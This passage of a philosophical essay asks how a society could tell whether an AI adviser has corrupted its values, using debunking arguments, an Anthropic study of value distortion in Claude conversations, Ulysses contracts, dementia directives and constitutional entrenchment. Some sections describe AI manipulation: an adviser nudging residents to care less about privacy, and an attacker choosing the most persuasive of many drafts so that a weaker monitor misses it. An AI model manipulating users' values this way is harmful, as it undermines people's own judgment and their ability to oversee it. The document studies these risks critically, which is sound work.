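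One objection is that this worry discredits too much, because nearly everybody's views on religion, politics and morality owe something to where they grew up. If the adviser's influence discredits the 40, then the influence of parents, priests and newspapers may discredit the 80, and the visitor's own values as well. Kahane raises a similar problem for philosophers who use evolution to attack only the values they dislike. If natural selection doesn't track moral truth, that also counts against the values they want to keep.

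Vavova replies that an irrelevant influence should worry people only when it gives them good reason to think they are mistaken. She imagines an experiment in which people read data about pet therapy and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then reveal that hidden images in a video had primed half of them to read the data that way. A participant now has a 50 per cent chance of having been primed, so she should become less confident. An experimenter could also be under some hidden influence, but she has no particular reason to think so and can carry on as before.

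The reason for doubt must be independent of the belief in question and the arguments for it. The participant can't cite her own conclusion as a sign that she escaped the priming, any more than Christensen's coffee drinker could. She can have reason for doubt even if nobody disagrees with her. Vavova points out that a bias everyone shares still gives people reason to distrust their thinking.

A resident could get evidence like this from the company. Suppose it secretly gave half the households an adviser that praised open doors and half an adviser that didn't, and 80 per cent of people in the first half now rate privacy below 40, compared with 30 per cent in the second. A resident who rates it at 25 and doesn't know which adviser she had can work out that the chance she had the flattering one is

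(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.4 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

She can do this calculation whatever she thinks of privacy. But to conclude that she is mistaken, she also needs a reason to think praise makes people misjudge privacy. A resident who regards the old attitude as nervousness may instead think praise helped her see clearly.

Cohen's case suggests a way round this. He considered Oxford and Harvard equally good places to learn philosophy. Vavova argues that if there is a fact about the distinction, something must have misled one group, so Cohen has reason to doubt his view without first deciding which university was at fault. Likewise, if there is a truth about privacy, a resident who considers the two advisers equally good guides has reason to doubt her rating without first condemning praise. But the argument won't persuade a resident who thinks the flattering adviser was the better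 guide, and thirty years of flattery might well make her think so.

Knowing that something has gone wrong may not help her correct it. In one of Vavova's variations, Cohen learns that the cook at one of the two universities has been adding a drug to the food that causes false beliefs no fact can change, but he doesn't know which university. He should lose confidence in his beliefs, but if he ate the drugged food, he may be unable to correct them. Vavova accepts that people sometimes get evidence of error that they can't use.

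### A search for distorted values

In *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere tried to apply a standard for causes to real conversations with Claude, an AI system. They examined 1,499,397 conversations from between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out clearly irrelevant ones, such as requests to fix code, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, assessed the remaining 110,233.

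The researchers first measured the *potential* for distortion, which arises when a user hands moral judgments over to the AI. In a severe case, a user might ask dozens of times whether she is a good person, or say she trusts Claude's ethical judgment more than her own. According to Anthropic, about 1 conversation in 2,100 reached this level. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have nearly 48,000 severe cases among them. In most conversations with moderate or severe potential, users had asked for the AI's verdicts, and they rarely argued with them.

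A conversation counted as actual distortion only if it contained evidence that the user had adopted a value or moral stance from the AI and had later regretted or disowned it because of the AI's influence. If a user thought about the AI's view, adopted it and felt that it truly represented her values, the change counted as genuine moral learning. The researchers found no actual distortion of values in the sample.

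We can learn very little about shared corruption from that result, because the rule relies on the changed person's own verdict. The recruit whose cult made her love jazz would count as a case of moral learning if she was happy with her new taste, and so would every contented resident of the town. The researchers warn that people may regret a change without telling the AI, or may not notice it for years.

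The rule for false beliefs required no regret from the user, only evidence that the AI had led them to believe something false or unfounded, or had made them more convinced of it. The researchers found this in about 0.048 per cent of conversations, and most of the users they describe still held the belief. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those in which people had adopted false beliefs received a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers could find cases that users had missed because they had a standard other than the users' approval, but they had no comparable standard for values.

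Claude also helped to define the levels of potential that it later applied. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 invent examples and ask a researcher to judge them until the model considered the boundaries clear enough. As a check, one person then rated 50 conversations. Opus gave the same rating 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time. The check didn't cover the rule for actual value distortion, and the researchers couldn't find any positive examples to test that rule on. The agreement is reassuring about careless errors, but Opus and the person could also agree because they shared a tolerance for AI influence.

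### The skill needed to recognise manipulation

If the manipulator is an AI system, the judge may have to be one too. Christiano has argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. An attacker might draft many messages, predict how the target will respond to each, and send the one most likely to work. A defender who predicts responses equally well can foresee the effect of that message and warn the target, but a much less skilled defender can't. Perhaps nobody in the town except the company that makes the adviser has anything as skilled.

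Dai pressed him on messages that look like ordinary conversation about morality. The attacker has seen all the drafts, while the defender sees only the one that arrives, which may be persuasive because it is right. Christiano replied that the defender would come to notice errors leaning in one direction. Suppose an attacker always picks the most persuasive of eight drafts against privacy. An honest writer's message falls among the most persuasive eighth of such messages 1 time in 8, or 12.5 per cent. The attacker's does so with probability

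1 − (7/8)⁸ ≈ 0.66.

One message from the top eighth is therefore about five times as likely to come from the attacker as from the honest writer, and a run of five is about 4,000 times as likely. But an honest person with an unusually good case against privacy could produce the same run. The defender can detect that someone is pushing, but can't call it a push towards error without knowing what good discussion would have concluded. Christiano accepts that nobody has a definition of ideal discussion.

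A defender could instead use a filter that flags anything an uncorrupted person would be unlikely to say. Dai worried that this would also catch people who had honestly changed their minds. The filter would have flagged the first person to condemn slavery in a slaveholding town. If people then kept quiet to avoid suspicion, the town's moral development would depend on which views the filter rated as likely.

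### Testing whether a change can be undone

In an online discussion of ideas that might permanently capture anyone who considers them, one commenter suggested testing whether a change in values can be undone instead of whether it is good. The commenter doubted that examining a person's mind could distinguish good reasons for adopting a value from bad ones, but thought it might be possible to tell whether the person could still be talked out of the value. The town could try a simple version of this test: have some residents spend a month hearing the best first-year arguments for privacy, then ask for their ratings again.

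People with opposite views of privacy can agree on the result of this test, but it is a poor test of corruption. Someone who has come to see slavery as wrong may be impossible to talk out of it, while a harmful fashion may be easy to undo. Comparing how easily people move in each direction doesn't settle the matter either. If people in the second town readily move towards 40 and people in the first never move back, those in the first could be trapped or could have learned something.

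The result also depends on which methods the testers may use, since hypnosis might undo nearly any change and a single leaflet would undo almost none. To choose fair methods, the town needs a standard for acceptable influence, so the regress returns. Reversibility is more useful as a reason for caution. The town can wait for better evidence while a change can still be undone, but it should look for that evidence now if the change is about to become permanent.

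### Records of influence

*Who's in Charge?* shows that even a large study can lack the evidence to explain a trend. For privacy reasons, the researchers examined conversations one at a time and couldn't follow anyone from week to week. Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited period, they studied trends in conversations that users had chosen to rate. Signs of potential distortion became more common in that set between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of people who gave ratings had changed.

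To judge the causes of a thirty-year change, the town would need at least:

- conversations linked to the same person over many years, along with her ratings of the same fixed cases at regular intervals;
- each version of the adviser, its instructions and the measure of success its makers trained it on;
- the answers the adviser drafted and didn't send, since selection among drafts may be the only trace of manipulation;
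- a list of who received which version and when, including people who received none;
- the standard for acceptable influence, with a date and worked examples from before the change.

The company shouldn't be the only holder of these records, because it could alter or delete them. Researchers could publish summaries instead of transcripts to protect residents, but in *Who's in Charge?* the AI-written summaries weren't always faithful to the conversations.

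Keeping the records would also be seriously harmful by the town's earlier values. The town would have to store residents' private conversations for thirty years to find out whether the adviser had wrongly taught people to care less about privacy. The first-year residents who cared most about privacy would probably have refused, which would leave the records with the same gap as the survey.

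## Advance directives that bind a person's later judgment

Besides answering the survey, a first-year resident who worried about the adviser could have signed a paper telling her family to keep the adviser out of her bedroom, even if she later asked for it. The paper would be a *precommitment*, an arrangement that makes a later change of mind harder to act on. It would also be a *Ulysses contract*, an instruction meant to overrule her own later wishes in stated circumstances. People already make such contracts with their doctors, so there is some evidence about how they work.

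### Ulysses and his crew

Homer's Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. His plan has the four parts of any Ulysses contract:

- an instruction: keep Ulysses tied up and row on;
- a trigger: the ship comes within earshot of the Sirens;
- someone who decides whether the trigger has occurred: the crew;
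- a way out: the crew unties him when the song has faded.

Jon Elster made this story his model of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He says people bind themselves when they carry out one decision now to make themselves more likely to carry out another later. The first decision has to start some process in the outside world, so a silent resolution doesn't count. It also has to be easier than the later decision would otherwise have been, as it is easier for Ulysses to have himself tied to the mast than to ignore the song. Elster thinks Ulysses is less than fully rational, since a fully rational man could sail past without being tied, but Ulysses knows his weakness and plans around it.

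Ulysses's crew could judge the situation because the wax in their ears kept them from hearing the song. The resident's family have no such protection, because they use the adviser too, and by the thirtieth year they may think it unkind to keep it from her. The goddess Circe had also told Ulysses exactly what the song would do and where he would hear it, whereas the resident would have had to guess how and when the adviser might change her.

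### The Russian nobleman

Derek Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will automatically give the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse, even if he begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard her husband as a corrupted later self.

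In middle age, the nobleman asks his wife to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she might plausibly feel that he can't release her from her promise, because she made it to the young man she loved and married, and revoking the document would betray him. He compares this with a smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes. The friend can refuse the smoker's later pleas because craving clouds the smoker's judgment. Most people think that someone whose judgment is clear can always release others from promises they made to him. The nobleman's judgment is clear, so his wife has to rely on the stranger idea that he is no longer quite the man to whom she made the promise.

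That idea also weakens the contract. If the older man is in effect a different person, it is unclear what right the young man had to give away that person's land. The older man may also have learned something, perhaps by seeing what happened when a neighbour divided up an estate. And a young man devoted to serfdom could have asked his wife for the same promise, and she would have had the same reason of loyalty to keep it. She might still refuse to revoke the document because the peasants need the land, but then she would be acting on her own view of what is right.

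His wife could also ask why he changed his mind. The young man expected comfort to wear down his ideals, so if her husband says he has grown fond of the house, he has changed in the way the promise was meant to guard against. If he says the peasants have asked for money instead because they plan to emigrate, he may have a reason the young man would have accepted. He could invent such a reason, but she could check it with the peasants.

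### When the earlier self comes back

Once Ulysses is past the island, the song no longer affects him, so his opinion of being tied up is worth having. If the nobleman's wife keeps her promise, her husband will probably remain a middle-aged man with neither land nor socialist ideals, and nobody with the young man's values will be there to tell her she did the right thing.

The difference affects how much anyone can learn from using such a contract. Suppose people who recover from a temporary loss of judgment later approve of 80 per cent of the interventions they needed and 30 per cent of those they didn't. If half of all interventions are needed, a person's approval raises the probability that she needed the intervention from 0.5 to about 0.73. People whose change is permanent might object whether or not they needed the intervention, and their objections would then be as uninformative as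 the town's approval.

Bipolar disorder often resembles Ulysses' situation because severe episodes recur, and people often lose the capacity to make treatment decisions during an episode and regain it afterwards. A *self-binding directive* lets someone agree, while well, to compulsory treatment in a future crisis. Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008, with an update in 2020, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023).

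A German study, *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, explains how these directives differ from ordinary psychiatric ones. The user can consent in advance to involuntary admission or treatment, and can't revoke that consent in the circumstances the directive covers. A representative of the treatment team also signs the directive, so the team can help describe those circumstances before anyone has to apply it. The user can presumably still change the document while well.

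Many people with bipolar disorder support binding advance directives. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed an online survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list in 2017. Of 932 respondents who reported a diagnosis, 719 (77 per cent) thought it was a good idea for an advance plan to hold even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode, 13 per cent were undecided and 10 per cent were against it.

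The researchers had usable written reasons from 565 people, 463 of whom supported the directives. Of these supporters, 411 (89 per cent) said illness distorts their thinking. One wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon." Of the 65 opponents, 26 said their thinking was valid when they were unwell, and 33 raised practical problems with writing or using a directive.

Many respondents knew what they were endorsing. About 62 per cent of those who gave reasons had spent time in hospital for their mental health, and 34 per cent reported at least one involuntary detention. Past detention was somewhat more common among supporters (36 per cent) than among opponents (25 per cent). But only 5.61 per cent of the mailing list completed the survey, and respondents read at the start of the question that some people think such a statement is a good idea. They also judged directives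 in principle, so the survey doesn't show how people feel after doctors have enforced one against them.

Gergel and colleagues say the main worry about these directives is timing. Doctors can prevent the most harm by acting early in an episode, when the person may still be able to decide for herself. If they succeed, she may never become seriously ill, and then even when she is well again, she can't be sure that she would have. Waiting until she has clearly lost her judgment avoids that problem, but by then she may have spent her savings or tried to kill herself.

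### When nobody comes back

People with advanced dementia don't recover to say whether they approve of their directives being followed. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She reads mysteries by turning to pages at random and paints the same picture every day. A medical student who visited her thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin imagines that years earlier, Margo had signed a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. Suppose she then catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

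Dworkin argues that respecting Margo's autonomy means following the directive. Her earlier decision still stands because she has since been unable to make the kind of decision that could replace it. He also distinguishes *experiential interests*, such as enjoying a sandwich, from *critical interests*, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo enjoys her days, but she may have thought that ending her life in dementia would spoil it, and Dworkin thinks she can still have a critical interest in avoiding that end after she has forgotten the interest. He allows that there may be other good reasons to treat her, but says treatment would violate her autonomy.

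The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that many people don't plan their lives as a whole in this way. They may also sign directives without knowing much about dementia, and a binding directive leaves them no chance to reconsider once they find out what it is like. Dresser thinks carers and the state should give priority to the patient in front of them, who is enjoying her life and would lose it if the directive were followed. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska takes a position between the two, arguing that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, even when they need help to act on those values. She thinks this gives their present wishes some of the authority Dworkin reserves for the earlier self.

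On Dworkin's view, the directive protects Margo's considered view of her life from an illness that has left her unable to defend it, while on Dresser's, it lets someone who never experienced Margo's present life decide that it isn't worth saving. Margo's happiness matters a great deal to Dresser because it shows what her life is like now, but it doesn't settle the dispute, since Dworkin accepts that she is happy and still thinks the directive should hold.

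### The Dutch case

In April 2016, a Dutch doctor euthanized a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia in a nursing home in The Hague. According to Aleteia's *Dementia patients can still be killed even with a change of mind* (2020), which relays reporting by CNN, the woman had written that she wanted to decide on euthanasia "while still in my senses and when I think the time is right". Prosecutors said she gave mixed signals after entering the home. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, and family members had to hold her down during the procedure.

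The woman's statement was seriously flawed as a Ulysses contract because it left her to decide when the time had come, although dementia would make her unable to do so. Someone else had to decide whether she would have thought the time was right.

Prosecutors charged the doctor with murder, arguing that she should have done more to establish what the patient wanted. Asscher and van de Vathorst describe her as the first doctor prosecuted since the Dutch euthanasia law of 2002. A court acquitted her in 2019, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in April 2020. It also threw out a disciplinary board's reprimand, as DutchNews.nl's *Supreme Court clears euthanasia doctor of murdering severe dementia patient* (2020) reports.

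The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) set out when a doctor may act on an earlier written request:

- The request has to ask specifically for death in a situation where advanced dementia has left the patient unable to express her will.
- The doctor may interpret the request in light of other evidence of what the patient intended, as well as its wording.
- The patient has to be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement.
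- There is reason to consult two independent doctors instead of one.

The patient's later behaviour may still prevent the doctor from following the request, if it shows that her actual condition isn't the one she described there. In terms of the four parts, her behaviour can show that the trigger hasn't occurred, which is narrower than a right to change her mind. The Court also said that a doctor should consider whether the patient might behave irrationally or unpredictably, and that this could be a reason to give her medication beforehand.

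The doctor who will carry out the request also has to decide whether a patient who pulls away is objecting to death or merely reacting to a needle. The independent doctors provide some protection, especially if they see the patient themselves. *Mutatis mutandis on euthanasia and advanced dementia in the Netherlands* counts rulings by five bodies in this case and argues that both Supreme Court judgments are fundamentally flawed.

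Such cases are rare, with fewer than 20 among people with advanced dementia between 2002 and the doctor's trial in 2019, according to Medical Xpress (2020). In *Judgment 2020-118* (2020), the Regional Euthanasia Review Committees applied the new ruling to a general practitioner who had relied on the written directive of a patient with advanced dementia, and found that the practitioner had acted with due care.

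### Quebec's advance requests

Since 30 October 2024, people in Quebec who have a serious and incurable illness that will make them unable to consent have been able to request medical assistance in dying (MAID) in advance, according to the Commission sur les soins de fin de vie's *Rapport annuel d’activités* (2025). The province had 3,463 registered requests by 4 October 2026, according to CP24's *Dementia doctors, provinces differ on question of advance consent in MAID* (2026). The number of resulting deaths wasn't yet available. These requests show that many people want to bind their later selves, but we can't tell from them how often a later self has seemed to object.

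One woman who signed a request told Lethbridge News Now that its conditions include losing the ability to remember her children. Her family and doctors could probably tell whether she had lost it. But Samir Sinha, a geriatrician in Toronto, told CP24 that the hardest cases will be patients who meet such a condition and still seem happy. Catherine Ferrier, a geriatric physician in Montreal who opposes euthanasia, doubts that anyone can validly consent to death by predicting how bad a future state will be.

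However, a strong argument for advance requests is that they could give people with dementia more time with their families. The campaign group Dying with Dignity says that some Canadians with dementia have chosen to die early, while they could still consent, because they were afraid of losing the chance. Similarly, Ulysses would have had to stop his own ears if he hadn't had the rope, and he would have missed the song.

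Federal criminal law still forbids these requests. Prosecutors in Quebec have given doctors some reassurance, but *Annonce d’Ottawa sur l’aide médicale à mourir* (2026), by the Quebec right-to-die association AQDMD, says some doctors have held back for fear of prosecution. So a person who signs a Ulysses contract can't be certain that anyone will carry it out.

On 27 October 2026 the federal government introduced a bill to permit advance requests. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Canada moves to allow advance requests for MAID with rigorous safeguards* (2026), the person would have to meet the conditions in the request and also be suffering intolerably at the time. That would protect a patient like Margo, who is plainly happy. But a request then couldn't bind her on the point Dworkin cares about most, her view that a contented life with dementia would be bad for her. Department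 of Justice Canada's *Bill C-41* (2026) explains that the change would apply only in provinces that pass their own laws on such requests. Alberta has already barred them.

### A contract against the adviser

Under the dementia laws, an earlier decision takes effect only when the person can no longer make a new one. Dworkin's argument about autonomy has the same limit. The town's residents can follow an argument, sign a lease and explain why privacy no longer matters to them, so neither these laws nor Dworkin's argument would let their earlier selves overrule them. Like the nobleman, the resident who signed the paper about her bedroom still thinks clearly but now has different values.

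Her family could claim that corrupted values are themselves a kind of incapacity. This would be dangerous, because anyone who disliked another person's change of mind could claim the same. A church could ask its members to sign a contract at eighteen that treated any later doubt as an illness. Psychiatrists can point to other signs that a person is unwell, such as going days without sleep, but the family in the town might have no evidence of incapacity apart from her new values.

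Choosing the trigger is just as hard. The resident means "if the adviser has corrupted me", but her family would then have to judge whether it has, which nobody in the town can do. "If I rate privacy below 60" is easy to check, but it would also apply if she had changed her mind for excellent reasons. She might do better to name a cause she fears, as the nobleman did, such as "if the adviser has been praising me for leaving doors open". But a narrow trigger, like a narrow rule for the adviser, is easy to get around.

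A milder instruction would make a mistake less harmful. The directive could require her to live without the adviser for three months before deciding whether to let it into her bedroom. Her family wouldn't need to know which of her selves had the better values, and she could have the adviser if she still wanted it afterwards. The wait would help against influences that fade, like the one Rahman and colleagues found, but might do nothing about influences that last, like that of Teng and colleagues' persuasive chatbot.

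### How much an earlier self counts

A person can give her earlier self's wishes some weight without always obeying them. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests thinking of a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for them all, and will soon hand that power to the next. She owes her future selves some weight because her decisions affect them, and may also owe some to past selves if their sacrifices put her where she is now. Pettigrew says she may perhaps give her own values a little extra weight, and that these duties don't fix exactly how much each self should get.

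The exact weights can decide the matter. Suppose the resident's first-year self scores keeping the adviser out of the bedroom at +8, and her present self scores it at −2. If the past self has weight *w* and the present self has the rest, the total is

8*w* − 2(1 − *w*) = 10*w* − 2.

The adviser stays out if the past self's weight is more than a fifth. Someone who gives the past self a weight of a quarter and someone who gives it a tenth would therefore reach opposite decisions, although both take the past seriously.

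Giving every year's self equal weight would avoid having to choose between them, but the older values would gradually lose influence, and a corruption that lasted long enough would outweigh them. If a resident's rating for privacy falls steadily from 80 to 40 over thirty years, her average rating is 60. If it then stays at 40 for another thirty years, the average over all sixty years drops to 50.

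Pettigrew's reason for counting past selves is also about what a person owes them, not how well they judged. A woman who has left a cult may have savings because she worked hard during the years when she believed everything its leaders taught. Gratitude might give her a reason to honour some of her younger self's wishes, but no reason to think that self was right.

As with the survey, the resident's reasons may be more useful than her verdict. If she wrote in her directive that she expected the adviser to make her careless, her family can look for signs that it did. The younger half of the town never signed anything, so a contract that binds them would need a justification other than their consent.

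## Constitutions and archives that bind a society's later judgment

The paper about the bedroom bound only the resident who signed it. If the people of the first year had written the same rule into the town's charter, it would also have bound children not yet born. Constitutions contain many such rules, and defenders of constitutions have often compared a nation to Ulysses. Jon Elster's later book *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes an early example from Spinoza, who observed that kings usually tell their judges to apply the law even against the king.

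Unlike a king who does this, people who write a constitution mostly bind others. In *Ulises revisitado*, Elster admits that he once took the comparison with Ulysses too seriously. He quotes the historian Jens Arup Seip, who said that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster finds this extreme, but probably closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are essentially acts of self-binding.

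### Who binds whom

In July 1789, Louis XVI gathered troops around Versailles, where France's constituent assembly was meeting. The assembly's constitution of 1791 forbade the king to bring troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its consent. The king had no part in making this rule.

A majority can also bind its successors. Suppose 51 per cent of a constitutional assembly want strong property rights but expect to be in the minority soon. They can adopt those rights by a simple majority and require a two-thirds majority to remove them. Where only some people can vote, the framers may do this to restrain people who gain the vote later.

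Framers do sometimes bind themselves, as when Hungary's constituent parliament of 1989–90 created a court that could strike down parliament's own laws. But Elster expects them to do so only against sudden passions, not lasting ones. Bulgaria's constitution of 1991 gave minorities weaker protection than any other new constitution in Eastern Europe, because the majority who wrote it shared the country's hostility to Turks. Much of the protection it did give came from outside pressure. Similarly, residents who already think privacy is unimportant won't write a charter to protect it, so anyone who wants such a charter has to get it adopted before residents' views change.

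Elster leaves out people who expect a lasting change in what they want, such as Parfit's Russian nobleman, because he sees no counterpart in constitutions. An archive of a society's values, kept to restrain its descendants, would be one.

Ulysses also had a crew to keep him tied to the mast. Elster points out that a society normally has nobody outside it to do this, so people who want a change badly enough can always act outside the constitution. AI could remove that option. If most of the world's powers agreed to set up one of the long-lived institutions described in *AGI and Lock-in*, its loyal AI systems could easily watch everyone else closely enough to stop a rival from forming. The institution might use this power to keep decisions democratic or to ensure reverence for a particular religion. People can end a bad constitution by revolution, terrible as that is, but they might never be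 able to end a bad rule enforced this way.

### The earth belongs to the living

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (September 1789), Jefferson argued that the dead have no rights over the earth, so one generation can't bind the next. He calculated from a French table of deaths that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every constitution and law naturally expires after that time. He thought the power to repeal laws left the living less free than automatic expiry would, because factions, bribery and unequal representation could keep a law in force against the majority's will.

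Madison replied the following February, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that regular expiry would breed factions, unsettle property and risk leaving the country without a government. He argued that the living can fairly inherit some obligations because they benefit from what the dead built and from wars they fought with borrowed money. He thought people could consent to old laws tacitly, by not objecting. Without tacit consent, even majority rule wouldn't bind anyone who came of age after it was adopted.

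Neither view helps the town much. Under Jefferson's rule, the charter would expire in the nineteenth year, when the privacy rating has dropped to about 55 and the voters have spent all that time with the adviser. If they rewrote the charter to suit themselves every time it expired, it would become a rolling baseline. Madison would take the residents' silence as consent, but their silence is no better evidence than their approval.

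Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have so much power today. According to Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, Holmes answers that individuals can't decide anything together until they have settled how to decide. By making those procedures hard to change, the founders enable later generations to act as a group. Holmes's *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* argues that the main flaw in comparing a constitution to Ulysses tied to the mast is that Ulysses already commanded an obedient crew when he gave his order, whereas a people without a constitution has no one who can command in its name.

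This is a good defence of fixed rules about elections, but a weaker one of a fixed rule about privacy. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that settling a procedure isn't really precommitment, since it rules out no particular decision. Limits on what a majority may decide are harder to justify. Ulysses was lucid when he gave his order and enchanted when he wanted to revoke it, but two generations can disagree about rights in good faith while both are lucid. His crew also had exact instructions, while judges have to interpret abstract principles. Waldron thinks a delay would be enough to guard against passing panics.

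Kis replies that people who are rational throughout may have reason to bind themselves to a procedure if it is more likely than the alternatives to produce correct decisions. He adds that Waldron's objections would also count against elected parliaments, whose members can use their own judgment and disagree with most citizens. Justifying an archive of values in this way would require showing that a society makes better decisions with the archive than without it.

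### Germany's permanent clause

Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, forbids any amendment that affects certain principles, including human dignity, democracy, the division of the country into states, and the states' participation in making federal law. The Federal Constitutional Court can strike down an amendment that breaks this rule. Two-thirds majorities in both houses can change most of the rest of the Basic Law.

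The drafters had in mind the recent collapse of the previous constitution, which had let a two-thirds majority change anything. In March 1933, the German parliament voted 444 to 94 to let Hitler's government make laws on its own, even laws that departed from the constitution. The police had already arrested many Communist deputies or driven them into hiding. A permanent clause would have denied the government an appearance of legality, but it probably wouldn't have stopped people who were willing to arrest their opponents.

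The drafters of West Germany's 1949 Basic Law resembled a patient who writes a directive after recovering from an illness, because they had seen what they feared and could describe it. They weren't entirely free, though, since the western occupying powers pressed them to decentralise the state. Elster notes that Article 79, which bans amendments to certain principles, doesn't list itself among the protected provisions. A parliament might therefore try to repeal the ban first and the principles afterwards, although lawyers commonly read such bans as protecting themselves.

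Fixed wording hasn't kept judgments fixed. In 1957 Germany's Constitutional Court upheld a law that made sex between men a crime. Since 2017 two men have been able to marry, though the constitution's guarantee of dignity has not changed. Many Germans consider this progress, and a more rigid clause might have prevented it. But the same flexibility could hide corrupted change. The town could keep a permanent clause on privacy while its judges came to believe that an adviser in every bedroom respects privacy.

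The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai examined more than 700 past and present constitutions and found permanent clauses in 28 per cent of them. These clauses most often protect the form of government. More than 100 constitutions protect a republic and some protect a monarchy, so founders seem mostly to make permanent whatever they have just set up.

Most constitutions don't bind many generations. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied constitutions written since 1789 and found that roughly half ended within twenty years, which is close to the limit Jefferson proposed. Constitutions that were easier to amend tended to last longer. So did those that included more social and political groups, with a life expectancy of 69 years for the most inclusive and 14 for the least. These are correlations, and peaceful countries may find it easier both to include everyone and to keep their constitutions.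 But Tocqueville, who helped draft France's constitution of 1848, also thought rigid limits were dangerous, and compared the French to lunatics who might become enraged if tied up.

### Holding the future to the values of 2026

A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* proposed holding later generations to the values of 2026. They doubt that any reflection process will produce values that are safe to pursue to the limit, and suggest not optimising too hard for any set of values and starting with changes that hardly anyone considers wrong, such as ending poverty. If nearly everyone later adopted values that people in 2026 would hate, the commenter thinks it would probably be because an all-consuming ideology had taken over. They concede that the same rule would probably once have locked in the worship of God and the obedience of wives.

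The proposal is attractive because it gives later people a fixed baseline that doesn't depend on their approval. A defender could add that an archive from 2026 could include everyone, whereas most earlier societies ignored the opinions of women, servants and the enslaved. That would remove some false alarms, but probably not all. The commenter lists replacing factory-farmed meat with equally tasty plant-based food among the uncontroversial changes, then wonders whether it belongs there. If people in 2200 banned meat altogether, an archive from 2026 might well set off an alarm, and people today disagree about whether that alarm would be false.

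### An archive from 1800

Suppose a country had stored a faithful record of its people's values in 1800, and officials had checked every later change against it.

Whether an archive would have set off an alarm at the abolition of slavery depends on the place and on whose values the archive held. An archive of Virginia's voters would have set one off, while an archive of all Virginians, about two in five of whom were enslaved, would have shown very large support for abolition. In Britain, where hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792, the alarm might have been weaker.

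In March 1861, Congress sent the states a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment allowing Congress to abolish slavery in a state. Few states ratified it before the Civil War ended the effort. If it had been ratified and obeyed, Americans could not have adopted the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in 1865.

Votes for women would have set off the alarm nearly everywhere. New Jersey allowed some women with property to vote in 1800 but withdrew the right in 1807. Recording women's opinions as well as men's might not have prevented the alarm, because many women had grown up believing that politics was for men.

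Religious toleration would have had mixed results. Virginia had guaranteed religious freedom in 1786, but Britain kept Catholics out of Parliament until 1829. The coronation oath to uphold the Protestant church, which Parliament had written more than a century earlier, contributed to that delay. George III believed the oath forbade him to admit Catholics, and his prime minister, William Pitt, resigned over the question in 1801.

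A turn to totalitarian rule would also have set off the alarm. Most people in 1800 could not vote, so they might not have missed free elections, but secret police, attacks on churches and mass murder would have horrified them.

These invented figures illustrate why the alarm can't pick out the last case. Each is the share of an 1800 archive that opposes one of the changes.

| Change | Share opposed |
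|---|---|
| Religious toleration | 60% |
| Abolition of slavery | 75% |
| Totalitarian rule | 85% |
| Votes for women | 95% |

Suppose an alarm sounds for any change that at least 80 per cent of people in 1800 would have opposed, and that this catches both totalitarian rule and votes for women. Lowering the threshold to 70 per cent adds the abolition of slavery, while raising it to 90 per cent leaves only votes for women. No threshold here catches totalitarian rule alone, because people in 1800 could object as strongly to an improvement as to a disaster. Totalitarian rule might, by luck, have drawn the most opposition, but nobody could rely on that without judging the changes by some other standard.

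A more selective alarm would respond to how a change happens. It could sound when a government silences its opponents or cancels elections. It would have sounded in Germany in 1933, but not when women gained the vote, which increased the number of people who could object. American abolition is a harder case, because it came through a war and the defeated southern states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment under pressure. The alarm would also stay silent in the town, where residents can still argue and vote.

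### What power to give an archive

How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose a society makes 1,000 major changes, of which 200 are corruptions and 800 are improvements, and the alarm sounds for 90 per cent of the corruptions and 80 per cent of the improvements. If every alarm blocks a change, the society loses 640 improvements to prevent 180 corruptions. That is worthwhile only if the average corruption does more than about 3.6 times as much harm as the average improvement does good. If an alarm only leads officials to publish a report, the 640 false alarms do little harm beyond taking up the time people spend arguing about them.

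The table ranks the powers an archive might have, from weakest to strongest.

| Power | Cost if the change is good | Cost if the change is corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a comparison with the old values | Opponents gain an argument | People may read it and carry on |
| Require a public answer | Officials spend time on a reply | The reply may satisfy everyone whose values have changed |
| Delay the change | Those it would help have to wait | The change goes ahead later unless somebody learns something |
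| Require a larger majority | A minority can block it | It passes anyway if nearly everyone approves |
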